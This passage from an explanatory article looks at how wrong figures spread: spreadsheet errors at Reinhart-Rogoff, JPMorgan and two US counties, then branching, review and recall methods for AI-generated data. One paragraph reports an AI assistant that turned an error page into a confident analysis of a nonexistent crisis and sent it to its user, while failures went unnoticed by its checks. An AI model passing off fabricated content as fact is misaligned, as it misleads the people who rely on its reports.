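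By then, politicians had used the result for three years. US congressman Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan, which the House of Representatives passed, cited it as the only evidence on how high debt affects growth. Britain's finance minister, George Osborne, and a leading European official, Olli Rehn, also cited the research. They might have favored spending cuts anyway, so the wrong figure's effect on policy is hard to judge.

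Herndon and colleagues could not reproduce the result from the data on Reinhart and Rogoff's website, because the data didn't specify which years and methods the paper had used. Reinhart and Rogoff sent them the working spreadsheet on April 4, 2013, and Herndon's group posted its critique 11 days later. The formula covered 15 countries instead of 20, so counting the countries in each average would have exposed the error in 2010, though it would not have settled the dispute over weights.

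### A risk figure that was too low

JPMorgan lost about $6 billion in 2012 on a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. In its own report, the bank partly blamed a spreadsheet, according to Treasury & Risk's *spreadsheet snags* (2013). The spreadsheet calculated Value at Risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a given period, and a formula error made the estimate too low.

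The formula divided by a sum when it should have divided by an average. With two values, the sum is twice the average, so the result is half what it should be. For example, suppose a price rises from $90 to $110 and the formula expresses the change as a share of the average price:

- Correct: (110 − 90) ÷ 100 = 20%
- Wrong: (110 − 90) ÷ (110 + 90) = 10%

Both results are believable, and the error doesn't add or lose rows. Calculating one value by hand would have exposed it. But Thorne and Collins note that the model lacked resources, the bank had approved it under pressure, and staff maintained it by copying and pasting. The lower estimate made the position look safer, but it did not cause the trades, so correcting the formula might not have prevented the loss.

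### Four years of excess taxes

A spreadsheet error in Gallatin County, Montana, caused property owners in Big Sky to overpay their fire taxes for four years. The overpayment totaled $8.3 million according to Reaney's *Gallatin County, BSFD officials explain mistake causing over-collection of fire taxes*, and more than $8.5 million according to the Mountain Journal.

County officials have described the error in two ways. One told a public meeting that the spreadsheet had counted a voter-approved tax twice. Another told the Mountain Journal that the county had kept using the tax rate voters had approved, although state law limits how much it can collect. Suppose the limit is $1 million and taxable property is worth $100 million, so the correct rate is 1%. If the property's value rises to $150 million, the rate should fall to about 0.67%. At the old rate, the county would collect $1.5 million.

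Under either explanation, rising property values would have made the error larger. They also helped hide it, because county officials assumed the extra revenue came from Big Sky's rapid growth. The annual audit didn't catch the error. The county's administrator explained that auditors check whether invoices match expenses but don't usually inspect spreadsheet formulas.

The fire district finally became suspicious because it also covers part of neighboring Madison County. The two counties had usually contributed about the same amount, but Gallatin's share began to rise sharply in 2022. The district at first thought Madison was collecting too little, but an outside review showed that Gallatin was collecting too much. Comparing the amount collected with the legal limit would have exposed the error in its first year.

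By the time the error was discovered in September 2025, the fire department had spent the money. Facing an annual shortfall of $2.3 million, it canceled equipment purchases and left four planned jobs unfilled. Nine months later, it asked the county for $225,000, according to Clancey in *Big Sky Fire District asks Gallatin County for $225K*. Refunds are very unlikely, partly because many properties have changed owners and it would be hard to establish who is owed what.

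### An extra $80 million

Sutter County, California, usually receives about $25 million a month from the state for its schools. In January 2026, it received $105 million. Someone in the state controller's office had added a row to an Excel file, so 11 counties received payments meant for others, according to CBS News' *California county returns millions of dollars after state sent incorrect school funds*.

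The names of all 11 counties begin with S, which suggests that the payments shifted down one row in the alphabetical list. Sutter received the money for Stanislaus, the county just above it, and Stanislaus received the money for Sonoma. The file matched payments to counties by row position instead of by a database key.

Thorne and Collins credit Sutter County with noticing the overpayment. Jefferson Public Radio's *Shasta, Siskiyou among 11 California county education offices mistakenly underpaid or overpaid* (2026) reports that the problem was discovered on January 28 but doesn't identify who noticed it first. By January 30, the state had paid the counties that had received too little. Sutter returned the $80 million in March and planned to keep about $200,000 in interest.

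This error involved almost ten times as much money as the one in Gallatin County but did less lasting harm, because someone found it while the recipients could still return the money.

No single check would have caught all four errors:

| Incident | A check that would have caught it | A check that could have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinhart and Rogoff | Count the countries in each average | Judge whether the result looks plausible |
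| JPMorgan | Calculate one value by hand | Count the rows |
| Gallatin County | Compare the revenue with the legal limit | Match invoices with expenses |
| Sutter County | Match each payment to the amount due by county name | Add up all the payments |

The last row shows why organizations should be careful with totals. If the right payments go to the wrong counties, the total doesn't change.

### Incidents involving AI

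None of the 121 EuSpRIG case descriptions identifies AI as the cause. This is weak evidence that AI-written calculations are safe, because many of the cases predate language models and a news report about a wrong total may not mention who or what wrote the formula.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents silent failures in an AI personal assistant in daily use. The assistant, which Wu runs, performs about 40 scheduled tasks, such as summarizing news. Over eight weeks, it had 22 failures that its automatic monitoring did not reveal at first. In one, a bug saved an error page where the system expected news. The model then wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and sent it to the user.

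These failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. People reading the output caught about 70% of them, although the system had 4,286 automated tests. The figures come from one system. Wu counted only failures that someone had found and fully investigated, so the longest-lasting ones may be missing.

The invented crisis resulted from bad input, not from a wrong join, filter or total. These failures need different remedies. If a system misreads a document, repeating the calculation gives the same wrong answer, so someone has to compare the figure with the document. If it joins two tables incorrectly, the error can be found by checking the result against the tables. To trace a public incident to an AI-written join, investigators would need the request, the code and the data as they were at the time. An organization that keeps only the final figure could not tell whether AI had caused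 the error.

The four detailed cases above are therefore better evidence of how wrong figures spread than of how often AI produces them. Once a wrong total is in a budget, it can do the same harm whether a person or a model wrote the formula.

### Testing results before release

A simple way to contain errors is to keep new results separate until they pass their checks. A shop could calculate its monthly revenue in a copy of its workbook, run the checks there, and update the shared version only if they all pass. If a check fails, everyone else still sees last month's figures.

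Larger organizations need to release related tables together. Many now keep their data in a lakehouse, a system that stores tables as files but lets people query them like a database. A lakehouse usually guarantees that each table updates completely or not at all. But *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco, 2025) points out that people who use several tables may still combine a new version of one with an old version of another.

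Suppose the shop has one table of completed sales for each customer and another with the overall total. Ana's pending $50 order is then completed, so her sales rise from $100 to $150 and the total should rise from $180 to $230. If the update fails between the two tables, anyone who calculates Ana's share of sales gets a wrong answer:

| State of the tables | Ana's sales | Total | Ana's share |
|---|---|---|---|
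| Before the update | $100 | $180 | 56% |
| After a partial update | $150 | $180 | 83% |
| After a complete update | $150 | $230 | 65% |

Each number in the middle row was right at some point, but together they give a share that was never right.

*Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (2026) describes a procedure that prevents such partial updates. It uses branches, which are separate versions of the data that can change without affecting the main version:

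1. The system creates a temporary branch from the main version.
2. It runs every step of the calculation on the branch.
3. It runs the organization's tests on the results.
4. If the code or a test fails, it leaves the main version unchanged and keeps the branch so that people can investigate.
5. If everything passes, it adds all the new tables to the main version at once and deletes the branch.

The procedure can catch only the errors its tests check for. If no test reflects the shop's definition of revenue, the system could release the $270 total of all orders as revenue, along with everything based on it.

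Tests can also stop working without anyone noticing. Wu found that 67 of the assistant's checks had done nothing for months because their instructions were empty. Wu now tests the checks by deliberately breaking the system to see whether they respond. The shop could similarly add a duplicate order to a branch and confirm that the system blocks the result.

New tests are most useful against errors that have happened before. In a review of 15 of the assistant's failures, Wu found that its rule-based checks had prevented none of them, but that the rules added afterward would block 87% from happening again. A new test is therefore worth writing whenever someone finds a silent error, though it probably won't catch the next unfamiliar one.

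### Separate branches for data agents

Separate copies matter more with data agents, which can change many tables quickly and may try several approaches at once. *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives agents their own branches. It borrows its main ideas from Git, which programmers use to track changes to code. Half of the researchers work at Bauplan, which uses the system in its commercial lakehouse.

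GitLake records a commit every time a table changes. Each commit lists the current version of every table, so people can later see the whole lakehouse as it was then. A branch points to the latest in a series of commits, and a merge adds the changes from one branch to another. People can let an agent work freely on its own branch but require human approval before it merges anything into the main branch.

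Agents can read real company data on these branches without changing the version other people use, as Tagliabue and Greco (2025) explain in *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*. The system stores only what changes on each branch instead of copying all the data, so creating a branch takes no more than about 80 milliseconds in 95% of cases. Bauplan's customers create hundreds of thousands of branches a week.

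These figures show that the method is fast enough for agents, but not how many wrong results it stops. Sheng and colleagues report that only about ten in 100,000 merges run into a conflict. A conflict means that two people or agents changed the same thing. Wrong figures can merge without a conflict, so the conflict rate doesn't measure how often figures are wrong.

The researchers also found a flaw by building a simplified model of the system and having software search it for problems. GitLake keeps a failed run's branch for inspection, but another agent can start a new branch from it, do unrelated work, and merge the result into the main version. In the shop, this could release Ana's new sales figure with the old total, which the procedure should prevent.

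Banning branches from failed runs would close this gap, but it would also stop agents from fixing a failed step and continuing from there. Sheng and colleagues leave the problem for future work. A possible compromise is to let agents repair a failed branch but require a complete new run before they merge it.

Branches also can't stop people from copying unreviewed figures out of the system. If someone reads $270 on an agent's branch and types it into a presentation, rejecting the merge won't correct the slide. An unreviewed figure should therefore carry a label wherever it appears, such as "$270, all orders, not yet reviewed". A label is easy to add, but people may ignore it or leave it out when they copy the number.

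### Several unreviewed answers at once

Human review may become the slowest part of the process. Suppose 200,000 branches a week contained 2,000 results that needed a person's approval. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 333 hours a week, which is full-time work for more than eight people. Reviewers under that pressure might approve results without reading them.

*Querying Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Tagliabue, 2026) suggests letting people use several versions of a table before anyone has chosen between them. Different versions can exist because a calculation is still running, nobody has reviewed it yet, or the original question was ambiguous. The proposal draws on supervaluationism, a theory in logic that counts a statement as true if it is true under every acceptable interpretation.

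For example, the three readings of the shop's revenue give $180, $220 and $270. The statement "revenue was more than $150" is true under all three, so the owner can rely on it without settling the definition. "Revenue was more than $200" is true under only two, so the system should ask the owner or wait for a review.

Comparing versions from several agents could save time when a decision needs only a rough figure, but agreement is reassuring only if the versions include the right one. If every agent used the same faulty join, all the versions would give the same wrong answer.

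### Finding everything built on a bad figure

Correcting a wrong figure doesn't automatically correct the decisions and calculations that used it. To recall the figure, an organization needs a record of which results depend on which others, so that it can find everything affected. Row-level provenance serves a different purpose, which is to trace a figure back to its source.

The affected results are those that used the bad figure directly, those that used these results, and so on:

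affected(*x*) = everything that uses *x*, plus everything that uses any of those results

Suppose the shop reported revenue of $270 instead of $180 and used it in three places:

| Result | Calculated from | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year's sales target | Revenue plus 10% | $297 | $198 |
| Advertising budget | 10% of the sales target | $29.70 | $19.80 |
| Staff bonus | Paid if revenue exceeds $150 | Paid | Paid |

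The advertising budget never refers to revenue directly, so a search for formulas that use revenue would miss it. The bonus does depend on revenue, but the correction doesn't change it. A recall could follow these steps:

1. Mark the bad figure and everything that depends on it as under review.
2. Correct the calculation on a separate branch.
3. Recalculate the dependent results in order, so that each uses corrected inputs. Here, the sales target has to come before the advertising budget.
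4. Compare the old and new results to find out which ones changed.
5. Release the corrected results together and tell the people who used the old ones.

GitLake can help with parts of this process. Each step in its code names the tables it uses, so the code records many of the dependencies. People can also restore a table to an earlier version. But restoring only the revenue table would leave the sales target at $297, and the earlier version might be out of date or contain other errors.

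A figure's record usually ends when the figure leaves the system. Reinhart and Rogoff's website listed 76 prominent media features on their research, but correcting their spreadsheet could not correct those features or Paul Ryan's budget plan. A company can at least record who exports a figure and why, so it knows whom to contact if the figure turns out to be wrong.

### Deciding which results to hold

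Holding every result for review would cause long delays, while releasing everything would let serious errors through. A rough rule is to hold a result if:

*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the result is wrong, *r* is the chance that a review would catch the error, *H* is the harm that a later correction could not undo, and *C* is the cost of the review and the delay. Suppose a figure has a 10% chance of being wrong and a reviewer would catch 60% of errors, the average in the spreadsheet experiments described earlier. A review is then worthwhile if *H* is more than about 17 times *C*. If the review and delay cost $100, *H* would have to be more than about $1,700.

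Nobody will know these numbers exactly, but the rule shows what to consider. The amount of money involved can be misleading, as the Sutter and Gallatin cases show. The harm also depends on how many people use the result and for how long. A formula that sets a tax every year deserves a careful review the first time, because an error will repeat until someone notices it.

Thorne and Collins recommend matching the level of scrutiny to the importance of the decision, not to the size of the spreadsheet. For AI-generated results, this could mean:

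| Use of the result | Reach and reversibility | Treatment before release |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring an idea | One person, easy to correct | Release it immediately with an "unreviewed" label |
| Weekly dashboard | Many readers, usually easy to correct | Require automatic tests |
| Large payment | Few recipients, but they may spend the money | Have a person match it to the amount due |
| Tax rate or published finding | Many people, hard to reverse | Have someone repeat the calculation independently |

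Holding all of California's school payments until someone had reviewed every row could have left schools short of money. The state could instead have held only the payments that differed sharply from the previous month's and sent the rest on time. That would have stopped Sutter's payment, which was more than four times its usual size, but comparing months alone might have missed wrong amounts that were close to a county's usual payment.

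A figure can also become more important after its release. The shop's owner might ask for total sales out of curiosity and put the answer in a budget three months later. Reviewers should therefore check any unreviewed figure when someone first uses it for a budget, a payment or a public report. Casual questions would still get quick answers, and reviewers could concentrate on the figures people are about to act on.
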